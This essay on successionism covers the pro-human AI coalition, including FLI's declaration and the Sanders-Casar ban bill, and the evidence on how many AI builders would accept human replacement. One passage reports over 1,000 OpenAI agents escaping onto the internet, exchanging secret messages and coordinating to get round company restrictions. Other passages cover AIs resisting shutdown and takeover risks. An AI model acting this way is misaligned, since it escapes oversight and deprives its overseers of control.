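If that summary is fair, Solfiac's word "disempowerment" fits Plan A well, but "extinction" doesn't. Alexander, in *Introducing plan A*, says he had been close to despair because the most likely outcome of uncontrolled progress looked like "oligarchy or extinction", so he at least sees the plan as a way to avoid extinction. Opposing a permanent ban is also weak evidence of what someone hopes for the species. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, notes that Alexander and Pinker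 agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it, and nobody concludes from this that Pinker wants posthumans to replace us.

Alexander's 2024 essay, in which friendly robots settle the galaxy, is better evidence for Torres's reading. But Alexander accepted that future only on certain conditions, which isn't the same as wishing for it.

### Why this is awkward for safety advocates

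Alexander's 2024 essay also helped make Page's remark and the e/acc posts widely known. Yudkowsky's institute employs some of the most determined campaigners for a treaty against superintelligence. If the public should worry about what Page hopes for, it seems fair to ask what Alexander and Yudkowsky hope for too.

MIRI answered that question in a footnote to a 2024 report, quoted by Truthdig. The footnote says that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic", and that humanity should build them once it knows how to do so safely. Yudkowsky and Soares's book says that humanity could still decide not to build superintelligence. It also warns against being "replaced by something bleak", which doesn't rule out being replaced by something that isn't bleak. Torres calls the book dishonest for leaving out the hope in the footnote. That seems harsh because MIRI had published the view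 under its own name, but someone who read only the book wouldn't know about it.

In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) extends the charge to the whole field as its founders conceived it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and Torres says it meant any event that would prevent a cosmic utopia full of digital posthumans. On that reading, making AI "safe" means making it deliver the utopia. Bostrom's definition was broader, covering outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Torres is right that this doesn't require *Homo sapiens* to survive. But many people now work on AI safety because they don't want to die, and they can use Bostrom's term without sharing his hopes.

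Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction, met this difficulty in an interview with the comedian Jon Stewart. Stewart was sympathetic to the warning. IBTimes UK's *Jon Stewart Mocks Trump Strategy on AI Self-Regulation* (2026) reports that he had been challenging Donald Trump's voluntary safety accord on television, and Previty's *This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined* (2026) describes him as shocked by what Coxon told him about the leading labs. But according to Torres, when Coxon suggested that people would eventually come round to his own vision of the future, Stewart flatly rejected the idea. Torres is an opponent paraphrasing Coxon, but if the account is accurate, Stewart accepted Coxon's warning without sharing his hope.

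This inconsistency doesn't make the warnings false. Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but doubts that anyone is close to building one. But the inconsistency does weaken the motive argument. An advocate who says Page can't be trusted to decide when AI is safe, because he wouldn't mind being replaced, has to accept the same objection to Yudkowsky deciding when to lift a ban. Advocates who argue from consent are in a better position because they can say neither man should decide.

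Torres and MIRI also disagree about policy. Torres wants a permanent ban, arguing that our species dies out whether superintelligence escapes control or does what transhumanists ask. MIRI wants to stop development until the technology is safe. Both can support the same treaty this year, but if engineers ever announced that they had solved the safety problem, only MIRI would have a reason to end the ban.

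### Choosing to change and being displaced

Transhumanists can reply to Torres that choosing to change is different from being replaced against one's will, so they can want the first and still object to the second. If every person who became posthuman did so freely, and nobody who refused came to harm, our species might dwindle over centuries without anyone being wronged. Torres's own position gives this reply some support. Torres holds that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in bringing it about, so if a species disappeared by free choice, its absence would not be a further harm.

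The reply is weakest on whether the choice would stay free. Altman argues for merging because we may not survive otherwise, and people don't usually call an offer voluntary when the alternative is to fade away. Much milder pressure could also make the choice less free. If enhanced workers did every job better, parents who wanted their children to earn a living would have to enhance them, much as few people today feel free to do without a phone. And if Alexander's chess example applies to merging, those who merged might give up their humanity and be displaced anyway.

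Another doubt about uploading is whether a computer copy of a person would be the same person, which philosophers have not settled. If it would not be, a person who uploads has chosen to die and leave a successor, probably without realising it. A population that uploaded itself believing otherwise would have replaced itself by mistake.

And the consent of people who change themselves doesn't cover everyone else. A farmer who never gets a brain implant would still live in a country run by minds she can't follow, under laws she has no real part in making. Plan A has the same problem, because even a unanimous vote to hand power to superintelligences would bind children not yet born, who might have no way to take that power back.

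## Pro-human framing as a coalition of left, right and religious groups

Torres and MIRI could support the same treaty while hoping for opposite futures. FLI has brought together people who disagree about much more, including Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, evangelical leaders, and unions representing teachers and actors. They share a pro-human framing, which presents AI policy as a choice between AI that serves people and AI that replaces them.

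### From a statement to a petition

FLI's one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, published on 22 October 2025, called for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. According to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence*, more than 800 people signed, including many who had signed FLI's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, which AI companies largely ignored.

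The language of replacement came from the people promoting the statement, not from its text. FLI's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Prince Harry, a signatory, as saying that AI "should serve humanity, not replace it". In the same release, Anthony Aguirre of FLI says that companies are racing towards AI "designed to replace people".

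FLI then began turning the phrase into a programme. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that FLI first tried the idea out at a meeting in Manhattan. In early January 2026, about 90 people gathered at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans without knowing beforehand who else was coming. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, people who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president, and Trump-supporting commentators. They agreed quickly, and 94% of them approved even the least popular position in the resulting declaration.

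FLI invited nobody from the AI industry, although Altman, Musk and Hassabis had endorsed the principles it produced at a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California. It left companies out because Emilia Javorsky, who runs its futures programme, had noticed that their interests eventually took over any meeting they attended. That was sensible, but it makes the 94% less impressive, because those with most to lose from the principles weren't there to argue against them. People who accept FLI's invitation to a conference on AI are also likely to be worried already.

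FLI released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* on 4 March 2026. Later that year Ekō, an online campaigning group, began asking the public to sign it. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) says the declaration's backers want help building "the largest public campaign on AI in history". Another Ekō page, *Pro Human Declaration*, sets a target of one million signatures.

### What the signers ask for

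The declaration has 33 principles under five headings: human control, concentration of power, the human experience, liberty, and the accountability of companies. It repeats the demand to prohibit superintelligence. Its other main demands are more detailed:

- Powerful AI systems must have an off-switch, and nobody may design them to copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist being shut down.
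- Independent reviewers must examine highly autonomous systems before development starts, with the power to say no.
- Chatbots must go through safety tests before release, as drugs do, for effects such as an increase in suicidal thoughts.
- AI companies must not receive government bailouts.
- Executives should face criminal penalties if they are responsible for catastrophic harm or for banned products aimed at children.

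The best answer to successionism in the text is one of its shorter principles, that AI systems must not receive legal personhood and that nobody should design them to deserve it. Faggella wants an AI with an inner life at least as rich as ours, and a company that followed this principle could not try to build one. The signers can believe that machines could matter morally, as long as they agree that we shouldn't make the kind that would. But if a company built such a mind by accident, the mind would deserve personhood and the signers would still refuse to grant it. Hanson, who compares full alignment to slavery, would have a much better case in that situation.

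By contrast, none of the 33 principles deals with altering people, whether through brain implants, genetic enhancement or uploading, although the preamble refers to an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. A religious conservative can therefore read the preamble as a rejection of transhumanism, while London Futurists, whose chair David Wood is a long-standing transhumanist, can sign the same document.

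The signers are varied, but the length of the list exaggerates their weight. More than 40 organisations backed the declaration when FLI released it, according to Attack of the Fanboy. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* now lists hundreds, but they include sportphotoevents.com, several groups that appear twice and an entry that reads only "Self". Perhaps a few dozen groups provide the support that matters, such as the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America, PauseAI and ControlAI. Some endorsements are narrower than the big names suggest. The Verge had to correct Nguyen's article because FLI had wrongly listed the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, when only the separate AFL-CIO Tech Institute had signed. Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, endorsed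 the declaration as an individual.

### Why each group joined

The religious signers mostly talk about human dignity and the family, but some object to more than others. Johnnie Moore, who leads the Congress of Christian Leaders, calls creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Kim is more moderate and fears that a race without "clear and morally informed parameters" would waste AI's potential to relieve suffering.

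Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies makes the broadest accusation. In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, FLI's release for the declaration, Hardin (2026) quotes him accusing both technology companies and the government of a "transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Senator Hawley made a similar charge, but only against AI companies. In the release, Toscano offers no evidence of what anyone at the companies or in government believes.

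The unions want a say in how employers and schools use AI. Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, missed the New Orleans meeting but helped to draft the text. Curi (2026), in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, reports that she wants politicians to promise to "make safety as important as innovation". She cited an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft as an example of a solution. It keeps students' data out of AI training and gives teachers more information about the technology. A union that negotiates such terms expects AI to stay in classrooms, so its position is very different from that of anyone who wants to stop AI altogether.

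Some parents are involved because of a death. Megan Garcia's son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, and she wants Congress to protect children from both social media and AI. "We don't trade lives," she told Curi, warning Congress not to offer parents a better online safety law in return for a bad law on AI.

Campaigners on the left and the right express similar distrust of billionaires. Bannon says that "the Oligarchs" lied about the dangers and have put "the nation and mankind in jeopardy". Alan Minsky, who runs the Progressive Democrats of America, accuses Altman and Musk of "utter contempt for the average person's welfare" and says that a threat to humanity's existence is no longer something "they even blink at". Minsky's version of the motive argument is about carelessness, so it doesn't require either man to want humanity replaced.

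The AI researchers are mainly worried about extinction. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, defends the 2025 statement as a request for adequate safety measures on a technology that, according to its own developers, "has a significant chance to cause human extinction". He says this isn't a ban "in the usual sense", although the statement he signed calls for a prohibition.

Of these reasons for signing, only Toscano's depends on what technologists want for humanity. Weingarten, Garcia and Russell would have the same reasons to sign if nobody had defended successionism.

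### What the declaration leaves out

The signers disagree most deeply about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field, says what we must do to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Moore thinks it is completely unnecessary, and the actor Stephen Fry calls it "a frontier too far". They and Malo Bourgon, who leads MIRI, can all support the same text because it prohibits superintelligence until certain conditions hold, but the alliance would split if those conditions were met.

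The declaration does not mention China. At the Pro-Human Assembly, which FLI organised in Washington on 15 September 2026, Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping. Bannon, who spoke next, wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party, according to Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. Someone could in principle pursue both, using chip exports as leverage for a treaty, but Bannon wants the quarantine before any domestic regulation, while Sanders wants cooperation on a pause.

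The text also doesn't name a body to enforce its principles. Sanders wants Congress to create one. Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes* that Bannon told the assembly Congress would take too long and that "this is going to have to be executive action". They disagree partly about speed, but the next president can lift a ban imposed by executive order.

Child protection laws can be hard for the coalition to agree on, even though child protection looks like its easiest subject. To limit what children can do with a chatbot, a company has to know which of its users are children, and some people who worry about AI also dislike age checks and digital identity cards. According to Spitfire News, this affected Humans First, a campaign group that signed the declaration. Its organisers were lobbying for a Florida bill that would require a parent's permission before a child could have an account with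 a companion chatbot. At a public meeting in Manhattan, they mentioned the bill briefly and otherwise avoided such topics. The declaration has three principles about children and families but none about age checks.

At least one signer, the Project Liberty Institute, had reservations and attached a note saying that some of the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration". The declaration also doesn't mention copyright, despite the actors' union's involvement, or data centres. The omission of data centres is odd because Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) lists opposition to them as something Sanders and Bannon already had in common.

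### One word for four kinds of replacement

The preamble first describes humans being replaced as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions", then in most jobs and in decision-making, and finally describes a fringe that would replace humanity itself. The drafters call all of this a "race to replace", although different people are responsible for each kind of replacement and stopping each would require different rules.

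| Who gets replaced | Who would do it | What the declaration offers |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Employers | Broadly shared benefits, and democratic support for big changes to work |
| Friends, carers and counsellors | Companies that sell chatbots, and the people who choose them | Safety tests, limits on addictive design, special protection for children |
| People who make decisions | Governments and companies that delegate to AI | Human power to override AI and switch it off |
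| The human species | An AI that nobody can control, or people who want a successor | No superintelligence for now, and no AIs that deserve personhood |

The first row is the weakest. Some form of "replace" appears four times in the declaration's preamble but nowhere in its 33 principles, and none of those principles would stop an employer from replacing staff with software. Ekō's petition page links to a *Guardian* article about New York nurses replaced by AI. The declaration calls for tests for chatbots and prison for some executives, but nothing in it would clearly have saved those nurses' jobs.

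The same page shows how easily the meaning of replacing humanity shifts. Ekō writes near the top that AI should "enrich humanity, not wipe us out". Further down, after complaining of disinformation, social division, lost privacy and experiments on children, it announces that "the race to replace humanity is on". Those may be serious harms, but none is an attempt to replace humanity. Ekō is more careful on the sister page, where it accuses billionaires only of racing to replace humans "across industries and societal roles".

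Even the word "superintelligence" means different things to different campaigners. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the 2025 statement, said in support of it that when big technology companies talk about superintelligence, they mean AI that imitates people, grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads". In the same release, FLI defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Existing chatbots could do what Gordon-Levitt describes, and a prohibition on superintelligence would not cover those activities.

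The looseness of the word "replace" helps campaigners reach more people. Curi notes that many Americans who worry about AI are thinking of jobs, the cost of living, mental health and their children. By using the word, an organiser can start a conversation with a nurse, a parent or a pastor without first persuading them that machines could kill everyone. The organiser can also direct all of their complaints at the same few companies.

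A better defence is that the four kinds of replacement might be stages of one process. Critch argues that automating enough of the economy could end in extinction. The drafters write that losing jobs and decision-making roles concentrates "ever more power in unaccountable institutions and their machines". If they're right, humanity would lose control gradually, through many ordinary decisions to hand tasks to machines, and a campaigner who waited for a dramatic takeover would act too late. This is a serious argument, but the preamble lists the stages without explaining why one should lead to the next.

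The accusation covers nearly everybody in the industry, a fault that critics can also find with successionist quotations. It is also easy to answer. An economist can point out that machines have replaced workers for two centuries while new jobs appeared, and an audience may think this also answers the warning about extinction.

Politicians can also exploit the breadth of the term "pro-human". A legislator who votes for labels on AI-generated pictures can describe that vote as pro-human at election time without taking a position on superintelligence.

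### Results up to December 2026

FLI has promoted the message through its "Protect What's Human" advertising campaign, which began in February 2026 with a budget of up to $8 million and ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. As a charity, FLI can't endorse candidates, so it can't easily turn a favourable poll, such as the one it published with the declaration, into votes for any one of them.

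The results in the states and at elections are mixed. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. His bill of rights on AI, which contained the rule on parental permission, passed the state senate, but the speaker of the Florida house denied it a vote. In New York, Alex Bores, a state legislator, lost a congressional primary that centred on AI safety.

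In September the alliance drew several hundred people to the Pro-Human Assembly. The speakers included Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, and Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House of Representatives. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day.

The most ambitious result so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar announced on 3 September. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* sets out its main provisions:

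- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence;
- a pause on advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a process for reviewing models;
- up to 20 years in prison for people who break or evade the rules, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies;
- a US policy of seeking international agreements, and using tools such as export controls, to stop superintelligence everywhere.

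The word "permanent" goes beyond the declaration. Bengio and MIRI could support a prohibition that scientists might one day lift, but under this bill Congress would have to change the law first. The mention of export controls, though, gives Bannon part of what he wants.

Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. One definition covers AI that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government. This is much clearer than "replace" because it concerns who holds power and leaves out jobs and friendships. The other definition covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

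That second definition is the bill's weak point because, as worded in the summary, it could ban AI that people already use. FLI's definition covers only AI that beats all humans at most cognitive tasks, but this one could cover AI that equals some unspecified human at a wide range of them, which the leading models already do. The sponsors could fix this by raising the threshold.

Neither sponsor quotes a successionist in announcing the bill, and the word "replace" doesn't appear in the announcement. Besides the safety promises that they accuse companies of breaking, they rely on recent accidents. The main one involved more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that found their own way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sutton's and Page's remarks had been in print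 for years by then, so the sponsors could have used them. (Musk's "success condition" post came a month too late.)

Sanders had also used technologists' remarks as evidence earlier in the year. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting the construction of data centres until Congress passed safeguards. The findings in a draft of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), open with warnings of catastrophe from experts and industry leaders. A press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes Musk saying that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could, and adds that Hassabis and Amodei would support slowing down if others did too. Presenting Musk as a frightened insider is more useful to Sanders than presenting him as a successionist would be.

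By early December the superintelligence bill had not become law, and its prospects were uncertain. The Democrats are about to take control of the Senate, with Chuck Schumer as majority leader. Duran (2026), in *Will Democrats bail out the billionaires?*, points out that Schumer has relatives and former staff working at OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta and Anthropic, and asks whether he will let the companies off. Duran is a fierce critic of Silicon Valley, and a senator can vote against a relative's employer, but the connections give campaigners a reason to watch Schumer. The bill would also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Mok (2026), in *The Tech Bros and the Pols*, reports that on 1 December Scott Kupor, the vice chair of the administration's task force on superintelligence, sounded conciliatory about some safeguards, which would be much weaker than a permanent ban, but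 also stressed innovation.

### Whether opposites can govern

A coalition that agrees only on what it opposes can often stop it. Governing is harder because someone has to choose among remedies, and every choice sacrifices something that part of the coalition cares about. An earlier left–right alliance against human cloning had trouble agreeing on how much to ban. Curi found that speakers at the Pro-Human Assembly largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards, but not necessarily on which ones.

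Humans First is a discouraging example of such a coalition. In March 2026 it brought dozens of New Yorkers together in a church hall, with organisers from both the Trump movement and the climate campaign Sunrise. A month later it relaunched as a group for conservatives only, under Amy Kremer, who helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Kremer says in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that she liked the original plan on paper but "it just wasn't going to work". In her experience, the left and right use different words and work in different ways.

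The group also had opponents on the right. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that David Sacks, one of the main architects of the White House's AI policy, had called it "a censorship power play" while the New York meeting was still going on. Other Trump supporters suspected it of being a front. Humans First grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, whose early funding came from a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Kremer replied that the group had separated from the centre before she joined and had taken no money from him. Even if she is right, a conservative who distrusts technology billionaires might well ask why one had funded the group's beginnings.

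But after the conservatives gave up on sharing an organisation with the left, they still asked for much the same rule. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. This is close to the independent review that the declaration demands and to the job Sanders and Casar would give their new agency.

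Weingarten answers the objection by saying that the alliance doesn't need to govern. She calls it a "key demanding coalition". The AFT alone could perhaps have made child safety an issue, but she thinks legislators get nervous when several unions, religious organisations and some of their usual opponents turn up together. Legislators then work out the details, as they do with most laws. This is a good reply when almost any version of a rule would be better than none, as with a rule that chatbots be tested before children use them.

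It works less well for superintelligence. A ban needs less agreement than a full system of regulation, because its supporters don't have to settle what AI is for. But they still need a definition that covers the right machines, inspectors who can find them, and a way to deal with China. A plan that combined half of Sanders's approach with half of Bannon's might be worse than either.

Some campaigners have started on that work through the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate alliance of more than 50 organisations that Aguirre co-founded. It lists projects to coordinate state, federal and international policy and to design AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair". It says its members come from technology, philanthropy, advocacy, policy and research. That may make it easier for them to agree on a plan, but the description leaves out the unions and churches whose support made the declaration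 unusual.

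## How common successionist views are among people who build AI

The Pro-Human AI Declaration calls the people who would replace humanity "an influential fringe". Journalists who have looked for these people agree that they are influential but disagree about whether they are a fringe. In an October 2025 essay for the *Wall Street Journal*, excerpted on Slashdot, David A. Price called their view "a niche position in the AI world". Seven months later, Sigal Samuel wrote in Vox that it "is not a fringe view", though neither writer had counted the people who hold it.

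### What the two reports rest on

Price used to sort AI people into optimists, who thought it would be easy to give AIs human-friendly goals, and "doomers", who wanted to halt development. Then he came across people who asked what was so bad about AIs pushing humanity aside, and he named them the Cheerful Apocalyptics.

Price's best evidence is his interview with Sutton. He asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied that there was nothing sacred about human DNA, and that if we really were holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK". This is blunter than anything Sutton told Patel, although it still depends on a large assumption. Price also quotes Faggella and repeats Tegmark's account of Page.

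Price asked Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft but doesn't speak for it, how many people think like this. Lanier said that AI researchers often discussed such ideas at dinners and parties. At conferences he had heard the complaint that people with children become excessively committed to the human species. But he said few people actually believe we should get out of AI's way. The idea could be common in conversation but rarely believed if a few believers talk about it a lot, or if many researchers enjoy arguing about an idea they don't hold. Party conversation is therefore a poor guide to how many people hold these views, and Lanier's own estimate is an impression from those parties.

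Samuel's report is based mainly on Faggella's Worthy Successor symposium, an invitation-only event at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Attendees came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence US AI policy. Faggella's talk drew loud applause. Samuel could name only the keynote speakers, so readers can't tell whether the company researcher who was fine with human extinction trains models or has a job further from building them.

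People could attend the symposium without agreeing with successionism. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". Samuel also attended, and wrote an article against successionism. Staff from AI companies may have come to argue, to meet people or out of curiosity. Samuel doesn't say how many of them were there, so there may have been only one from each company. The couple of dozen people who stayed for drinks were also divided, and some were transhumanists who hoped to keep a version of humanity going.

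Faggella greeted Carson by telling him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". He may have been joking, but if he was even roughly right, the people at his symposium were too unusual a group to show how common successionist views are.

Faggella's earlier party in San Francisco is no better as evidence. Futurism's *Perchance to Dream* repeats his claim that the guests included founders of companies worth up to $5 billion and "most of the important philosophical thinkers" on human-level AI. The claim comes from his own LinkedIn post, and hosts tend to describe their guests favorably.

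Other writers have since repeated the two reports, which makes the evidence look larger than it is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), an academic paper, states that ideas about AI succeeding humanity have "gradually gained momentum", and cites Samuel's article. Showing that a view is spreading would require measuring it at least twice. What Price called a "niche position" became a headline about the industry's leading figures in Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, though Sutton had stated his views openly and hadn't said he hoped AI would wipe out humankind.

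### What surveys have asked

Nobody seems to have asked a large sample of AI researchers, or the staff of a leading AI company, whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity.

Instead, people are most likely to cite *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who questioned 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. The researchers had all recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences. Some were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5%. The median was 10% among those asked specifically about this happening because humans failed to control advanced AI.

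These numbers are forecasts, and a researcher who answers 30% might be horrified by the prospect, resigned to it or pleased. Grace and colleagues also asked how good or bad advanced AI would be for humanity in the long run, but they gave human extinction as their example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so a successionist had no way to say that extinction wouldn't be bad.

A campaigner could also misuse the survey's finding that about 38% of respondents would be most optimistic "for humanity's future" if AI progress were faster over the next five years. The question was about what would be good for humanity, so the answers can't be used to identify people who are indifferent to humanity. Similarly, 70% thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, but this doesn't prove that they fear extinction, because the examples of safety research they saw included making AI systems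 easier to understand and more robust.

Two smaller surveys have the same limitation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The other 23% might include a few successionists, but they could just as easily think that no catastrophe is coming. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) is closer to questions of value. About two-thirds of the 254 AI researchers who answered one of its questions thought that sentient AI capable of suffering could exist one day. Shiller's argument for replacement needs an assumption like this, but people can accept the assumption and conclude only that we should avoid building such AIs.

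The best public evidence about company staff is a petition from July 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, asked the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" AI development. Fortune (2026) put the number above 1,300. Far more people signed than have attended Faggella's events. Signing doesn't prove that someone rejects succession, since Faggella also wants international coordination, but the petition makes it seem unlikely that people who build AI are generally impatient for it to replace humanity.

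### Estimates by insiders

In the essay that gave successionism its name, Critch estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, "feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals". He based this informal estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues. Many, he wrote, had told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

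Critch has probably discussed this with more AI developers than any journalist has, so his guess deserves some weight. But he didn't choose his colleagues at random, and someone known for working on extinction will hear more than his share of strong opinions about it. He also gives no tally. (Elsewhere in the essay he predicts that 1–10% of *all humans* will tolerate an economy that gradually squeezes people out. That is a separate guess about the future, even though the range is the same.)

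*Why I am not a successionist* gives a much higher estimate, based on an impression that "a large fraction" of the AI safety community would endorse replacement by "a sufficiently aligned and advanced AI". This may be compatible with Critch's estimate because the two use different definitions. Critch was asking who would accept extinction within our lifetimes in exchange for something else, while the essay is about people who would choose a very good successor over a human future. Given his conditions, Scott Alexander might fit the essay's description, but he wouldn't fit Critch's. The share of successionists in the same group of researchers could be 2% or 40%, depending on the definition.

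Yoshua Bengio told CNBC that an elite "fringe" in technology wants AI to replace humans, according to Futurism's *Intelligence gives power. So who's going to control that power?*. The Daily Star's *AI Pioneer Warns* reports that he acknowledged this group was a small minority. Bengio's and Lanier's remarks are consistent with Critch's, because even 10% of a field is a small minority.

All of these people could be underestimating how common successionist views are, if those who hold them keep quiet. Faggella told *Wired* that the big AI companies know human-level AI is likely to end humanity but don't discuss it, because "the incentives don't permit it". He may be right about the incentives, but staff who had never thought about the matter would also be silent, so their silence doesn't show that they hold successionist views.

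A campaigner can safely say today that some people who build AI would accept human extinction, that well-placed insiders think such people are a small minority, and that nobody has measured their share. The claims "the people building AI want to replace us" and "nobody in the industry thinks that" both go well beyond this evidence.

### How much a small number matters

Suppose Critch's range is right. If 1% of developers are successionists, a randomly chosen team of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one. If 10% are, the chance is 88%. One engineer doesn't usually decide what a company builds, and the rest of the team can check that engineer's work. A single successionist is most dangerous where one person can do harm alone, for example by stealing a model or disabling a safeguard.

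If one person controls a company, the views of its other employees and the average view in the field may hardly affect its top decisions. The table lists how much power the best-known speakers have and the evidence that they would accept human extinction.

| Speaker | Power over a leading AI company | Evidence that he would accept extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton | None | Strong: he said so to reporters, with conditions |
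| Faggella | None, though he brings company staff together | Strong, for an AI that meets his conditions |
| Verdon | None; he runs a computer hardware start-up | Moderate: he denied that what survives must be human |
| Page | Large, through his votes at Google's parent company | Weak: Tegmark and Musk both report that he welcomed a digital future, but only Musk reports that he accepted extinction |
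| Musk | Direct control of xAI | Weak: he seems to hope that humans survive |

The evidence is weakest for the people with the most power, which also weakens the motive argument. Of these people, Musk has the most direct control over his company. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* that Musk said in March 2026 he was rebuilding xAI from the ground up, a month after his rocket company SpaceX had bought it. If Musk came to think that humanity should make way for AI, he wouldn't need to persuade 10% of the field before acting on that view. Finding out what he thinks therefore matters more than finding another hundred people who agree with Sutton.

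In Vox, Samuel makes a broader case that successionists influence money and politics. Andreessen praised e/acc thinkers, and Garry Tan and the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan invested in Verdon's company, which is trying to build extremely energy-efficient computers. Altman once posted to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me". These connections are real, but investors can want efficient computers without wanting a new species, Tan has explicitly rejected replacing humans, and Altman was boasting about speed. Samuel shows that powerful people like e/acc's enthusiasm for fast progress, but not that they share its founders' indifference to biological life. The article also doesn't name the think tanks at the symposium or say what their staff thought of it.

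Critch argues that people who don't mind human extinction might become powerful later, even if they are a small group now. He expects them to build businesses that run without humans, and to gain wealth and power as those businesses grow. They could work together without agreeing on their reasons or even revealing them. A reader replied that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold the large majority of economic and political power, so the harder task is to convince them that extinction is coming.

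The reader is surely right about today's economy, but Critch is describing one in which machines already do most of the work. If companies without humans are more profitable, owners who build them will have a competitive advantage, even if they love humanity and only want to stay in business. Successionists might speed this up, but it doesn't depend on them.

### What a proper survey would ask

A useful survey would ask about each of the four claims separately, so that nobody could mistake a forecast for a wish:

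1. How likely is it that AI will replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence within 100 years? How likely is it that humans will die out as a result?
2. Suppose humans died out and AIs carried civilisation on. Would that be bad, good or neither?
3. Would it be better than a future in which humans stayed in charge?
4. Should people try to bring it about? Would you?

Researchers should randomly vary the wording of the second and third questions. Some respondents would read that the AIs were conscious, others that humanity had dwindled by choice over many generations, and others that everyone alive had been killed. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey of AI authors, already does this. Its *FAQ* reports that four versions of its question about extinction all got similar answers. Answers about successionism would probably vary much more, and the differences would show how many people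 accept only the gentle version.

Many people who publish AI papers work at universities, so the sample should include staff at the leading companies, with separate results for managers and safety teams. Getting enough of them to reply would be hard, since only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part. Even a modest bias in who replies can badly distort an estimate of how common a rare opinion is. If successionists were twice as likely as others to respond, a true figure of 3% would come out at nearly 6%. AI Impacts' *AI hopes and fears in numbers* describes a partial remedy. The organisers offered money and wrote vague invitations about "progress in the field", so that people couldn't decide whether to take part based on their views about extinction.

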